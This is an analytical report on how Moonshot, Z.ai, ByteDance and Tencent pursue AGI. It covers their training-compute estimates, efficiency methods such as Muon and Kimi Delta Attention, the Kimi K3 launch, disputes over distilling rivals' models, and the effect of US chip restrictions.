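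Yang had a technical reason for wanting both. At the time, models improved mainly because companies trained larger ones, and each new model made the data from earlier users less useful. He expected learning from users to matter more eventually, as it already did for the image generator Midjourney, and warned that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. He wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's approach to business, while Liang Wenfeng made the opposite choice at DeepSeek.

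Yang thought every lab would catch up on the basic method of training a large model to predict the next token, but that two harder problems remained. One was to represent everything, including 3D scenes and all the files on a hard drive, in a form a model can process. The other was to get models to produce their own training data, because good human text was running out. He compared AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation had to work with the data cable unplugged.

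He also put unusual weight on context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. He said a billion tokens of context would solve today's problems. In 2024 Yang wanted the model to reread everything, including its whole history with a user. Liang later also treated missing context as the main obstacle, but his answer was continual learning. Yang's belief in long context helps explain why Moonshot has since done so much research on processing long texts with less computing power.

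Computing power was, in Yang's words, "a necessary condition". He said the best models of the time had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, and he was "quite confident" that Moonshot would reach 10^26 within a year. It did not come close. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), published 17 months later, gives its largest model 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which allows an estimate by the usual formula:

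6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3% of what Yang had expected. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, but that is very unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

The shortfall did not change Yang's stated goal. At the AGI-Next meeting in January 2026, he said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. According to ChinaTalk, he was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot. The quote is weak evidence of how the company behaves, though it agrees with what Yang had been saying for two years.

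He also said that intelligence is unlike electricity, because tokens from different models are not interchangeable, and that future models would need more "taste". Eddie Wu took nearly the opposite view in his speech that September. Each view suits the speaker's business, since a cloud company gains if customers buy tokens in bulk without caring much whose model produced them, while a start-up with one family of models needs customers to care which model they use.

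### How Moonshot saves compute

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had therefore focused on fundamental research and efficiency (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). The table gives the gains Moonshot reports for four of its methods.

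| Method | What it mainly saves | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Muon optimiser | Training compute and training text | Same result from about half the text |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Memory and time on long inputs | Up to 75% less memory; up to 6 times faster output at 1 million tokens |
| Attention Residuals | Training compute | Same result with 20% less compute |
| Four-bit parameters | Memory and time in inference | About twice the output speed |

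Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The usual optimiser, AdamW, calculates each parameter's adjustment from that parameter's own history. Muon adjusts a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong patterns don't dominate the weaker ones. The model then learns more from each token. Halving the number of tokens halves the computing power needed for training, but the finished model still needs as much to run.

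Jordan's group had tried Muon on small models. When Moonshot used it on very large ones, some of the scores that determine which earlier tokens a model pays attention to grew out of control. Moonshot fixed this with QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters responsible whenever a score passes a limit. *Kimi K2* reports that the whole training run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's errors that can force a lab to return to an earlier version and repeat days of work. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that the leading open models released since 2025 with published training recipes use Muon as their main optimiser, at least among mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

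**Kimi Delta Attention (KDA)** uses a memory of fixed size in place of the data that ordinary attention stores on every earlier token. Ordinary attention needs this data because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek's V2 compressed the data rather than replacing it. For each new token, a model with KDA looks up what it has already stored under a similar label, compares that with the new information and stores only the difference. Older information gradually fades from the memory.

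A fixed-size memory loses some detail, so Moonshot uses KDA in three of every four attention layers and ordinary attention in the fourth. The 75% saving results from this ratio, because three quarters of the layers no longer store data on every token. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the sixfold speed-up comes from an experimental model given a million tokens of input. A chatbot user asking a short question would notice little difference. Agents benefit most, because they have to process long records of their own work, both in training and when working for customers.

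*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper from another developer, describes experiments on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters in which KDA replaced Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method that also uses a fixed memory. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points. This result supports Moonshot's choice of KDA over similar methods, but the experiments did not test the company's bolder claim that a model with KDA outperforms one that uses full attention throughout.

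Moonshot's Kimi K3 processes text through 93 layers. Each layer in a language model normally adds its result to a running total, so in a very deep model the early results become a small part of that total. K3 uses a method called Attention Residuals, which lets each layer give different weights to the results of earlier layers. To limit the computing resources this requires, Moonshot groups the layers in blocks of up to 12, and each layer weights the totals for the blocks instead.

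The grouping may have its own drawback. *DepthBench* (2026) finds that models with this block version stop benefiting from extra layers, possibly because the blocks grow as the model deepens. It tested models of 16 to 32 layers, with blocks of at most four layers. K3's blocks are three times that length, so the problem could be worse in K3, although Moonshot may have found that the savings outweigh it at full size.

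Moonshot stores most of the parameters of its recent models as four-bit numbers, which a chip can read from memory faster than longer ones. Shortening the parameters after training usually harms models that write long answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot avoided this damage in K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, by simulating four-bit numbers during the last phase of training.

Scarce computing power probably explains part of this research, though Zhang's account also flatters her company. American labs have good reasons to look for the same savings, and they publish less about what they find. Moonshot made Muon reliable on a model with a trillion parameters, but it did not invent the method.

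### Kimi K3 and the return to larger models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), better design, data and training methods let K3 gain as much from a given amount of compute as K2 would have from about 2.5 times as much. K2 already used Muon, so this gain comes on top of Muon's.

A company that makes its training 2.5 times as efficient can either train a model as good as its last one with 40% of the compute and serve it cheaply, or train a much better one. Moonshot chose to train a better model, increasing total parameters from 1.04 trillion to 2.78 trillion and active parameters from 32.6 billion to 104.2 billion.

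According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot justifies this choice by dividing progress into two parts, the compute that goes into a model before release and the compute that goes into reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Developers of open models had made fast progress on the second part while staying near a trillion parameters. Moonshot argues that if they all keep applying similar training to models of similar size, their results will converge while the best closed models pull further ahead.

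DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released earlier in the year, has 49 billion active parameters, and Liang did not expect to start training a model with about 150 billion before the end of 2026. So Moonshot, with much less money, got most of the way to that size before DeepSeek had started training such a model.

Moonshot didn't say in its launch post how many tokens it trained K3 on. If it used 20 trillion, as assumed earlier for DeepSeek, the final run took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If it kept K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it used about 50 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 operations. On these estimates, K3 would have taken four to ten times as much training compute as K2, but only about an eighth to a third of the 10^26 operations that Yang had hoped to reach by early 2025.

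The reported hardware fits this estimate. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, a substantial part of Moonshot's total compute. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and it would not name the chip. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so at the speed assumed for DeepSeek the final run would take between 18 and 45 days. On H20s it would take four to ten months, leaving very little time for anything else in the year between K2 and K3, so the chips were probably among the faster ones.

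White House official Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A person familiar with the company confirmed that it had access to some Blackwell chips outside China but didn't say whether it had bought or rented them. Renting was generally legal at the time. As of July, Moonshot had not said what hardware it used, according to *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own "DeepSeek moment"* (O'Brien, 2026).

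K3 came closer to the American models than most people expected. Artificial Analysis gave it 57 on its index in July, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (The firm revises the index, so these scores are probably not comparable with its later scores for Qwen3.8-Max and Fable 5.2.) Gordon writes that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

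Moonshot itself was more modest, conceding that K3 trailed both American models overall and that users would notice the difference. The gap is widest on very hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%.

### Who waited for chips

K3's size made it expensive to serve. Each token takes 3.2 times as much arithmetic as with K2, so before any savings from KDA, the same chips can process only about a third as many tokens. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. Gordon puts the price at $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Fable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3, unlike R1, was "not priced as a discount substitute".

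K3 is more expensive to use than its price per token suggests. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost $0.95 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as K3.

Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. The pause doesn't show that the company made customers wait to protect its experiments, which would be strong evidence of an AGI strategy. Moonshot may have moved every suitable chip to inference and still run short. The pause is better evidence about Moonshot's decision months earlier to train a model that it would struggle to serve.

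That decision also has a commercial explanation. Programmers pay well for the best coding model, and Moonshot sells one through Kimi Code, alongside an office product and a version for large companies. Its adviser put annual recurring revenue above $200 million in May. A cluster of 20,000 chips would cost $350 million a year even at $2 an hour per chip. Investors therefore have to cover much of the research, and they had just put in another $2 billion at a valuation of over $20 billion. Moonshot's position is like DeepSeek's on a smaller scale, but Yang has less control over how long his investors will wait and relies more on sales to persuade them.

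Moonshot has also begun using its models to save compute. An early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. *Kimi K3* describes one case in which the model cut the running time of a kernel for Attention Residuals from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. People still chose the research questions, but this is the sort of help Liang wants from DeepSeek's models.

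K3 also affected other Chinese developers. Three days after its launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which is nearly as large. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that K3 had started a new round of the "arms race". Z.ai was planning a model of about 3 trillion parameters.

### Tang Jie's roadmap

Z.ai began with a decision by Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua in 2019 to stop its work on knowledge graphs and graph neural networks, two methods for working with networks of facts, and move everyone to large models. The laboratory was doing well internationally in both fields, and ChatGPT would not make large models popular for another three years. Tang told the AGI-Next audience in January 2026 that AGI is worth investing in because it needs long investment without quick results.

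His roadmap, as ChinaTalk translates it, starts from what people can do and models can't:

- **Combining the senses.** People merge what they see, hear and touch into one perception. Tang wanted models that do the same from the start, and he made this a priority for 2026 because he thought agents would need it to complete long tasks on phones and computers.
- **Memory and continual learning.** He distinguished a person's short-term, working and long-term memory and added a fourth level, the knowledge that humanity writes down. Models need the whole system.
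- **Reflection and self-awareness.** A model should be able to criticise its own work and explain why it produced something. Tang said experts disagree about whether self-awareness is possible for a model, and that he was "somewhat supportive" of the idea. He even thought AI might one day be conscious.

Tang said that once a model can complete long tasks, it will be able to do a whole job instead of separate pieces of one. He thinks it can move into robots and the physical world only after that. Liang puts the stages in a similar order, but he is content to add the senses later, while Tang considers them urgent.

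Tang also used the word "superintelligence", but for something milder than Wu's self-improving machine. He meant a system that might exceed human ability "in certain areas" because it could store more, write more complicated logic and search faster than people. A chess program partly meets that definition. His idea of AI with an occupation is more ambitious and close to AGI in the ordinary sense.

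For 2026 he planned to keep enlarging models while looking for new methods, which he called scaling the unknown. He wanted new designs that could handle very long contexts and compress knowledge better.

Tang also warned against overexcitement about China's open models. People compare them with what American companies have released, he said, but most American models are closed, and the real gap "might still be widening". Six months later, K3 and GLM-5.2 had brought open models closer to the best public ones than they had been since 2024. This weakens Tang's warning but doesn't refute it, because his point was about what outsiders can't see, and American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell.

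### Customers, investors and chips at Z.ai

Tang gave an example of how products help Z.ai's research. After the company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users asked the model to program a complete game of Plants vs. Zombies from a single instruction, and the result was full of bugs. Z.ai then collected many real programming environments and used them for reinforcement learning, so the model could run its code to check whether it worked.

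Government customers offer less of this. ChinaTalk describes Z.ai as focused on serving the state, and an office that buys a system for handling documents has little reason to pay for a model that can do a researcher's job. Z.ai would probably have drifted towards applications if such customers set its priorities, but customers cover little of its research budget. Most of the money comes from investors, to whom the company promises AGI in its filings.

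Z.ai's ties to the state have led to US trade restrictions. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the company, also known as Zhipu, to the Entity List, so exports to it require a license. This restriction is in addition to the controls on particular chips that most Chinese labs face.

In work published by the institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimated that Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing from July 2024 through June 2025. At the recent price of $7.19 an hour per chip, that would rent about 3,400 of Nvidia's B300s for a year.

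GLM-5.5, the model Z.ai has been trying to finish, has roughly 3 trillion parameters. If about the same share of them is active as in K3, the model uses around 110 billion for each token, and training it on 20 to 50 trillion tokens would take those 3,400 chips between seven weeks and four months. On its old budget, Z.ai could have done the final run but few of the experiments that should come before it. Either its research spending has grown a great deal since then, or it is taking a risk that Liang refused to take at DeepSeek.

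### What distillation saves

Labs can partly make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers.

Suppose a model solves a difficult programming task once in 100 attempts. In reinforcement learning, it has to write about 100 long solutions to find one worth learning from, and it learns nothing from tasks it never solves. If a stronger model supplies a working solution, the weaker one can learn from it directly. This saves the lab nearly all the computation spent on failed attempts, as well as the cost of paying an expert to write the answer. Yang said in 2024 that examples of how a model should behave cost more to obtain than ordinary training text, and that generating them could cut the cost by several orders of magnitude.

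The method saves much less computing power in the first phase of training, when a model reads trillions of tokens, because processing a token takes the same computing power whoever wrote it. It also works less well as the student model's ability approaches the teacher model's, because the student has fewer answers left to copy.

Labs routinely distill their own models. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into the model it released. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, in a statement quoted by O'Brien, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities". It later made similar accusations against Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but objects to competitors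 using it to gain powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them.

Beijing calls the American accusations "groundless" but doesn't address their details. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to train K3, but he gave no evidence.

The dates limit how much his charge could explain. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on June 9, and K3 came out five weeks later. Moonshot must have finished the long first phase of training well before then, so Fable's answers could have improved only the last part of training. Earlier Claude models had been available for much longer, and the dates don't rule out copying from those. But however many answers it copied, Moonshot would still have needed the computing power to train a model with 104 billion active parameters.

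American companies also copy Moonshot's work, with its permission. The American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and the coding company Cursor built one of its main products on the same model. Moonshot publishes its models' parameters so that others can use them in these ways, while Anthropic does not publish Claude's. That difference matters more to the dispute than the technique does.

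### The delays reported in November 2026

A delay at Z.ai was the first sign that copying had become harder. The Business Times reported on November 26 that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, according to two people familiar with the matter, but had not done so. One of them partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. That person said Z.ai still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule on remote access to chips could push the launch into early 2027 or later.

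This account rests entirely on unnamed sources, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the newspaper. When the article appeared, GLM-5.5 was at most a few weeks late, which is common in software. The explanation is more interesting than the delay, because someone who knows Z.ai's plans implied that the company had been relying on American models. A friend of Z.ai would not invent this, but a critic might, and readers can't tell which the source was.

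Three days earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. This probably holds only for some tasks, since Z.ai would otherwise have little reason to train GLM-5.5. Z.ai probably wants to combine the new design with the larger size, as Moonshot did with K3.

Moonshot's problem lies further in the future. People familiar with the company said it usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become twelve or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. K2 and K3 were a year apart, so the six-month figure is accurate only if improved versions such as K2.5 count as major releases. Doubling the interval could then mean a wait of a year for an improved version and perhaps two for an entirely new model.

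If development time depends mainly on compute, a doubling of that time also implies that about half of the compute Moonshot uses for research is outside China. Nobody has confirmed this, and even the location of Alibaba's 20,000 chips is unclear. Chinese chips could eventually replace some of the lost compute, but the researcher quoted by Tom's Hardware said that buyers had to wait several months for them, and thought that training a frontier model on them was difficult or impossible.

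## ByteDance and Tencent: AGI research inside consumer platforms

Moonshot and Z.ai need investors to fund their research, but ByteDance can fund its own with advertising on TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and Tencent can use revenue from games and WeChat. Either company is probably more likely to give up on AGI to focus on its products than because it lacks money. Improving an app with hundreds of millions of users brings immediate returns, while AGI research may never bring any.

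### What ByteDance has said in public

ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, makes the models behind the company's chatbot, Doubao. On December 3, 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager, explained the division's plans at an award ceremony for young researchers. According to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), no Seed manager had publicly explained its thinking so fully before. Seed released the text the next day, and 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026) reprints it in full.

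Zhu said ByteDance was committed to AGI and to pursuing the upper limit of intelligence. He didn't define AGI, but he hoped it would cure diseases and reveal new laws of physics, a goal closer to superintelligence than to software that does office work. He admitted that Seed was well behind the leading American labs and might never lead the world.

Zhu had a reason to sound ambitious, because ByteDance wants to hire people like those in the audience. Two decisions he described are better evidence than his words, because both require ByteDance to give something up. One is not to invest in any other developer of general-purpose models, which leaves ByteDance with no share in a rival's success if its own researchers fail. Alibaba and Tencent will each have such a share, because Alibaba owns part of Moonshot and Tencent owns part of DeepSeek.

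The other decision is not to distill competitors' models. Zhu accepted that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But he expected it to become less useful, because future models may do more of their thinking in internal numbers that outsiders can't read. He was more worried that distilled data hides mistakes. Suppose Seed changes the way it pre-trains a model, then adds several trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers. The finished model will do well whether the change was good or bad, so the researchers can't tell whether it helped. A lab that hopes to overtake the models it is copying needs to know this, even if a company that only wanted a good chatbot could do without it.

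Doing without other companies' answers takes a lot of computing power. Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, of which models wrote at least half. He said that getting 100 trillion good synthetic tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion and throwing most of them away. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 50 billion active parameters would need:

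2 × (5 × 10^10) × (10^15) = 10^26 operations

Training a model of the same size on all 200 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less computation than generating them. Generating them would occupy the 20,000 H100s assumed for DeepSeek for about 145 days. The chips would be running inference during that time, although the purpose of the work is research.

### What executives reportedly told the staff

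ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, stepped down as chief executive in 2021 but has become closely involved with Seed. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports his remarks at a meeting of the whole division in late July 2026. Zhang said he could accept Seed's models trailing the industry for a time. He called coding a key field but warned the researchers not to let it entirely dictate their direction. He said distillation only copied what Anthropic's Claude could already do, and that it could bring Seed closer to Claude but could hardly take it further.

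Zhu's speech confirms the ban on distillation, which makes the rest of the leak more believable, though other details still depend on unnamed sources. AI商业评论's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) says Zhang vetoed distillation three times, most recently after Moonshot released Kimi K3. 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026) reports that he doesn't expect Seed to catch up with the best models before 2029 or 2030. If that is accurate, Zhang is prepared to accept trailing the best models for several years. This makes sense only if he thinks the competition will still be undecided by then, so he probably doesn't believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently.

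ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, took the same position at a company-wide meeting on August 6. He said that solid technical foundations were key to achieving AGI in the long run, and denied that outside pressure had led to the ban (吕, 2026, *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会*). Seed also looks for unusual use of other companies' models and filters its training data to prevent researchers from quietly ignoring the rule.

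AI商业评论 asks whether ByteDance banned distillation to disguise its inability to keep up. Its language model ranked 21st on one global leaderboard at the time, while Kimi K3 ranked second. But distillation would have been the quickest way to improve that ranking, so a company that cared mainly about appearances would more likely have allowed it.

### A model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters

LatePost also reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. A day later, the Financial Times reported that the model would have up to 10 trillion parameters and that pre-training had begun. Its report, summarized in 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), cited three people with knowledge of the project. They said pre-training usually takes three to six months and that ByteDance would decide the model's exact size later.

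ByteDance had not responded when 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) covered the story that day. In December Zhu said only that Seed's next model would be much larger, so the company has not confirmed the figures. A person close to Seed told LatePost that the plan was "like a gamble", an attempt to leap past competitors instead of chasing them with models of the same size.

The table gives a rough estimate of how many chips such a model needs if 4% of its 10 trillion parameters are active, as in the earlier estimate for Alibaba, and the chips run as fast as those assumed for DeepSeek.

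| Training tokens | Operations | H100s needed to finish in six months | H100s needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 19,000 | 39,000 |
| 200 trillion | 4.8 × 10^26 | 77,000 | 154,000 |

ByteDance has more computing power than any other company in China, according to LatePost, so the first two rows look feasible for it. The third would be hard even for ByteDance. Zhu said the American labs use several times as much training text as Chinese companies, and adding parameters without more text would waste much of the effort.

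ByteDance can probably afford the chips. In May, Bloomberg reported that the company's managers were considering capital expenditure of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, the latter four times the 2025 total (邓 and 张). Even $70 billion is more than Alibaba originally budgeted for three years. But some of the money would presumably pay for the machines that run TikTok and Douyin, and ByteDance may not have approved either amount.

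Getting the best chips may be harder. AI商业评论 says one of Seed's arguments about distillation came after ByteDance deployed Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States doesn't allow their sale to China, so any that ByteDance uses legally are abroad. ByteDance hasn't said how many it uses there or whether the large model runs on them. Even the smallest number in the table is about ten times what the November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company use at one foreign site without a license. A six-month training run that began by early August would finish just before February 17, 2027, when existing data centres start to need licenses, but the next model would have no such grace period.

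Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. Zhu said Seed had used only them to pre-train its Seed-OSS models, published in 2025, and wanted to do larger runs on the next generation. The Seed-OSS work shows that ByteDance has the necessary software and experience, but those models are far smaller than the planned one, so it doesn't show that ByteDance could train 10 trillion parameters on Chinese chips.

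### Seed Edge and world models

In early 2025 ByteDance created Seed Edge, a group within Seed for long-term research, and exempted it from the quarterly goals and performance reviews that apply to the company's other staff. A researcher there can spend a year on an idea that fails and not get a bad review for it.

One result was Ouro, a set of four small language models that pass each token through the same layers several times. An ordinary model needs more layers, and so more parameters, to do more computation on each token. Ouro reuses its parameters instead, which saves memory but not computation. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar design. If the reports are right, Seed Edge published a version of the idea almost a year before OpenAI released a leading model that uses it.

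In July 2026 Seed released EdgeBench, a set of very long tasks that measure how well an agent learns from its surroundings. Seed says it found a regular relationship between an agent's experience and its performance, similar to the one between a model's size and its ability. This is research on continual learning, which Liang Wenfeng thinks is the step between today's agents and AGI, though EdgeBench measures such learning without providing a method for producing it.

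ByteDance has also described world models as one path to AGI. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) finds that ByteDance and Tencent have invested more heavily in world models than other Chinese developers. Zhu talked about robots in his speech but didn't use the term "world models". Seed trains its robots directly on top of its general-purpose model so that they benefit from what the model has already learned.

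ByteDance's strongest model generates video, a field that Liang Wenfeng ruled out for DeepSeek. Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, quickly gained a reputation as the best in the world (陈 and 高). A video generator has to learn something about how objects move, so researchers can defend it as a step towards a world model. But Seedance's sales have more to do with entertainment, and LatePost partly blames their slower growth since the spring on a slowdown in China's short-drama industry. Because of Seedance, people at ByteDance also came to believe that training a much larger model than their rivals' would be worthwhile, the idea behind the 10-trillion-parameter plan.

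### Doubao's users

More than 200 million people use ByteDance's Doubao every day. Doubao models processed over 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, more than ten times as many as a year earlier, and ByteDance's cloud service had 49.5% of the Chinese market for models on public clouds (上海证券报's *时隔四年，字节跳动新调整* (2026)).

These users appear to have diverted Seed's research at least once. Seed 2.0, the language model it released in February, won praise inside the company for handling a surge in consumer use over the Chinese New Year holiday. LatePost reported that Anthropic was meanwhile winning over programmers with better coding models, and that China's big companies then realised they had missed their chance. Z.ai and Moonshot, which had far fewer users to serve, were already clearly ahead of ByteDance in coding. ByteDance later hired Guo Daya, a core researcher at DeepSeek, to improve Seed's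 coding.

ByteDance now tries to shield research from product demands, though not completely. In August it set up four new departments in Seed's language-model team, one for pre-training data, one for reinforcement learning and two that adapt models to products (TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026)). This should mean the other researchers get fewer requests from the app teams. Meanwhile, Doubao is becoming more commercial. Since the November shopping festival, it has been sending large numbers of users to Douyin's shops (字母榜).

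### Tencent before and after Yao Shunyu

Tencent was slower to put AGI at the centre of its plans. In May 2023 its founder, Pony Ma, told shareholders that in an industrial revolution, bringing out the light bulb a month earlier didn't matter much. The company mostly added AI to existing products, and didn't insist on using its own models. In February 2025 it put DeepSeek's R1 into its Yuanbao chatbot and began testing the model in WeChat's search. This was sensible for an app company, but it suggested that Tencent's own Hunyuan models weren't good enough.

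In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist, after more than a year of trying to recruit him. He had worked on agents at OpenAI and had earlier proposed ReAct, a widely used method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. He took charge of Tencent's language models and the computing systems that train them, and reported directly to the company's president (零态LT's *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026)). In July 2026 Tencent added the multimodal models to his responsibilities.

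At a Tencent Cloud event in Beijing on June 5, 2026, Yao said that "in China we should establish a long-term AGI organization", as translated in CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). He said the organisation would need basic knowledge, products and frontier exploration. He called establishing it his personal goal, so the statement doesn't commit Tencent, although he made it in conversation with the head of Tencent's cloud business.

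He had joined Tencent partly for its products. *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (黄, 2026) reports him saying that modern training methods were like a hammer that could hit any nail, and that the harder task was finding good nails, of which Tencent had many. Its products could also supply context, the background information that Liang Wenfeng thinks models lack. Tencent has an advantage here because people use WeChat to talk to colleagues, pay bills and read the news. But it can use this information only as far as users and regulators allow, and the problems that are good for Tencent's business won't always be the ones that lead to AGI.

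Yao soon changed how Hunyuan worked. 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, reports that Yao threw out large amounts of poor training data, had the researchers design models together with the Yuanbao team, and made users' experience the goal instead of leaderboard scores. The last two changes look like moves towards applications, but they could also help research, since a lab that trains for a leaderboard can overestimate its progress.

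The models have grown quickly from a small base:

- Hy3, which Tencent previewed in April 2026 and finished in July, has 295 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active. That is a fifth of the active parameters in Kimi K3.
- Hy4 followed in November with around 700 billion parameters.
- Tencent expects the next generation to be much larger again (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026)).

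In June, CNBC had reported Yao's view that the way forward in China was smaller models that did basic tasks more reliably. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant that Tencent should get the basics right before building anything bigger.

Hy4 also shows that the team doesn't always put users first. When one user complained that it sometimes takes too long to answer, the team replied that it had built Hy4 to be as intelligent as possible, and offered the cheaper Hy4 flash, which it trained to reason more briefly. A company that cared only about its chatbot would probably have fixed the delay before releasing the larger model.

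Yao has also changed Tencent's multimodal work. 36Kr's *姚顺雨重整腾讯多模态路线* (2026) describes a shift from generating content to building models that understand context and act in the world. Its headline places him closer to Liang Wenfeng than to Fei-Fei Li, the American computer scientist whose company builds 3D world models. Qian's description of Tencent as a heavy investor in world models may therefore be out of date.

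### Yao's diagnosis of Chinese AI

In January 2026, on the same panel at which Lin Junyang put China's chances at 20%, Yao named two structural limits. The first was chip production. China had plenty of electricity, he said, but lacked advanced lithography machines and mature software for its own chips. The second was weak demand from businesses. American companies pay more readily than Chinese ones for software that makes their staff productive, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad.

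He thought attitudes mattered more than either. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said China may not have enough people willing to "break new paradigms or take very risky bets". Pre-training a large model is difficult but known to be possible, so a good Chinese team expects to master it within months, and with few chips. Researchers there prefer such problems to long-term memory or continual learning, which may not be achievable at all. He blamed this caution on the economy and business conditions as well as culture.

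The evidence on business demand mostly supports him. ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, sells about half of the AI model access that Chinese customers buy, but it took in only about 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in 2025. 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) estimates that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot together earn just over $2 billion a year from AI, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Better American models explain part of that difference, as the article acknowledges. Demand in China is also growing fast, and Volcano Engine's internal target for 2026 was over 40 billion yuan.

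His claim about risk is harder to test, and ByteDance provides a partial counterexample. In late 2024 Seed introduced Hyper-Connections, which carry information between a model's layers in several parallel streams instead of one. Zhu said they made some models learn 1.8 times as fast, and DeepSeek developed the idea further for V4. Hyper-Connections were clearly an invention, but they improve the usual kind of language model, and Yao was asking for alternatives to it. Seed Edge answers his complaint better, because ByteDance designed it to make risky research safe for the people who do it.

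Yao's own work at Tencent fits his diagnosis. He said there was no secret to Hy3, because building a large model was now fairly trivial and mostly a matter of good infrastructure and data. Starting with infrastructure and data was reasonable, since Tencent needed to catch up before it could lead. But the company has not yet shown that it will support a project whose outcome nobody can predict.

### How the two companies divide their chips

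ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba don't publish how much of their computing power goes to research. Lin described how deliveries crowded out experiments at Alibaba, but outsiders have only usage and spending figures for ByteDance and Tencent.

ByteDance's models process 180 trillion tokens a day, so they get through the 1,000 trillion tokens in Zhu's example in less than six days. The comparison is loose, because more than half of the daily tokens come from image and video models, and reading a token usually takes less computation than generating one. Still, it suggests that ByteDance, which has many more chips serving users than DeepSeek or Moonshot, could make a great deal of training data by borrowing those chips for a few weeks, or at night when fewer people are using them.

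Usage in June also fell short of the 250 to 300 trillion tokens a day that ByteDance had planned for. LatePost gives weaker demand for video as a reason, not a lack of chips. If the company bought enough chips to match the plan, some may have been free for research.

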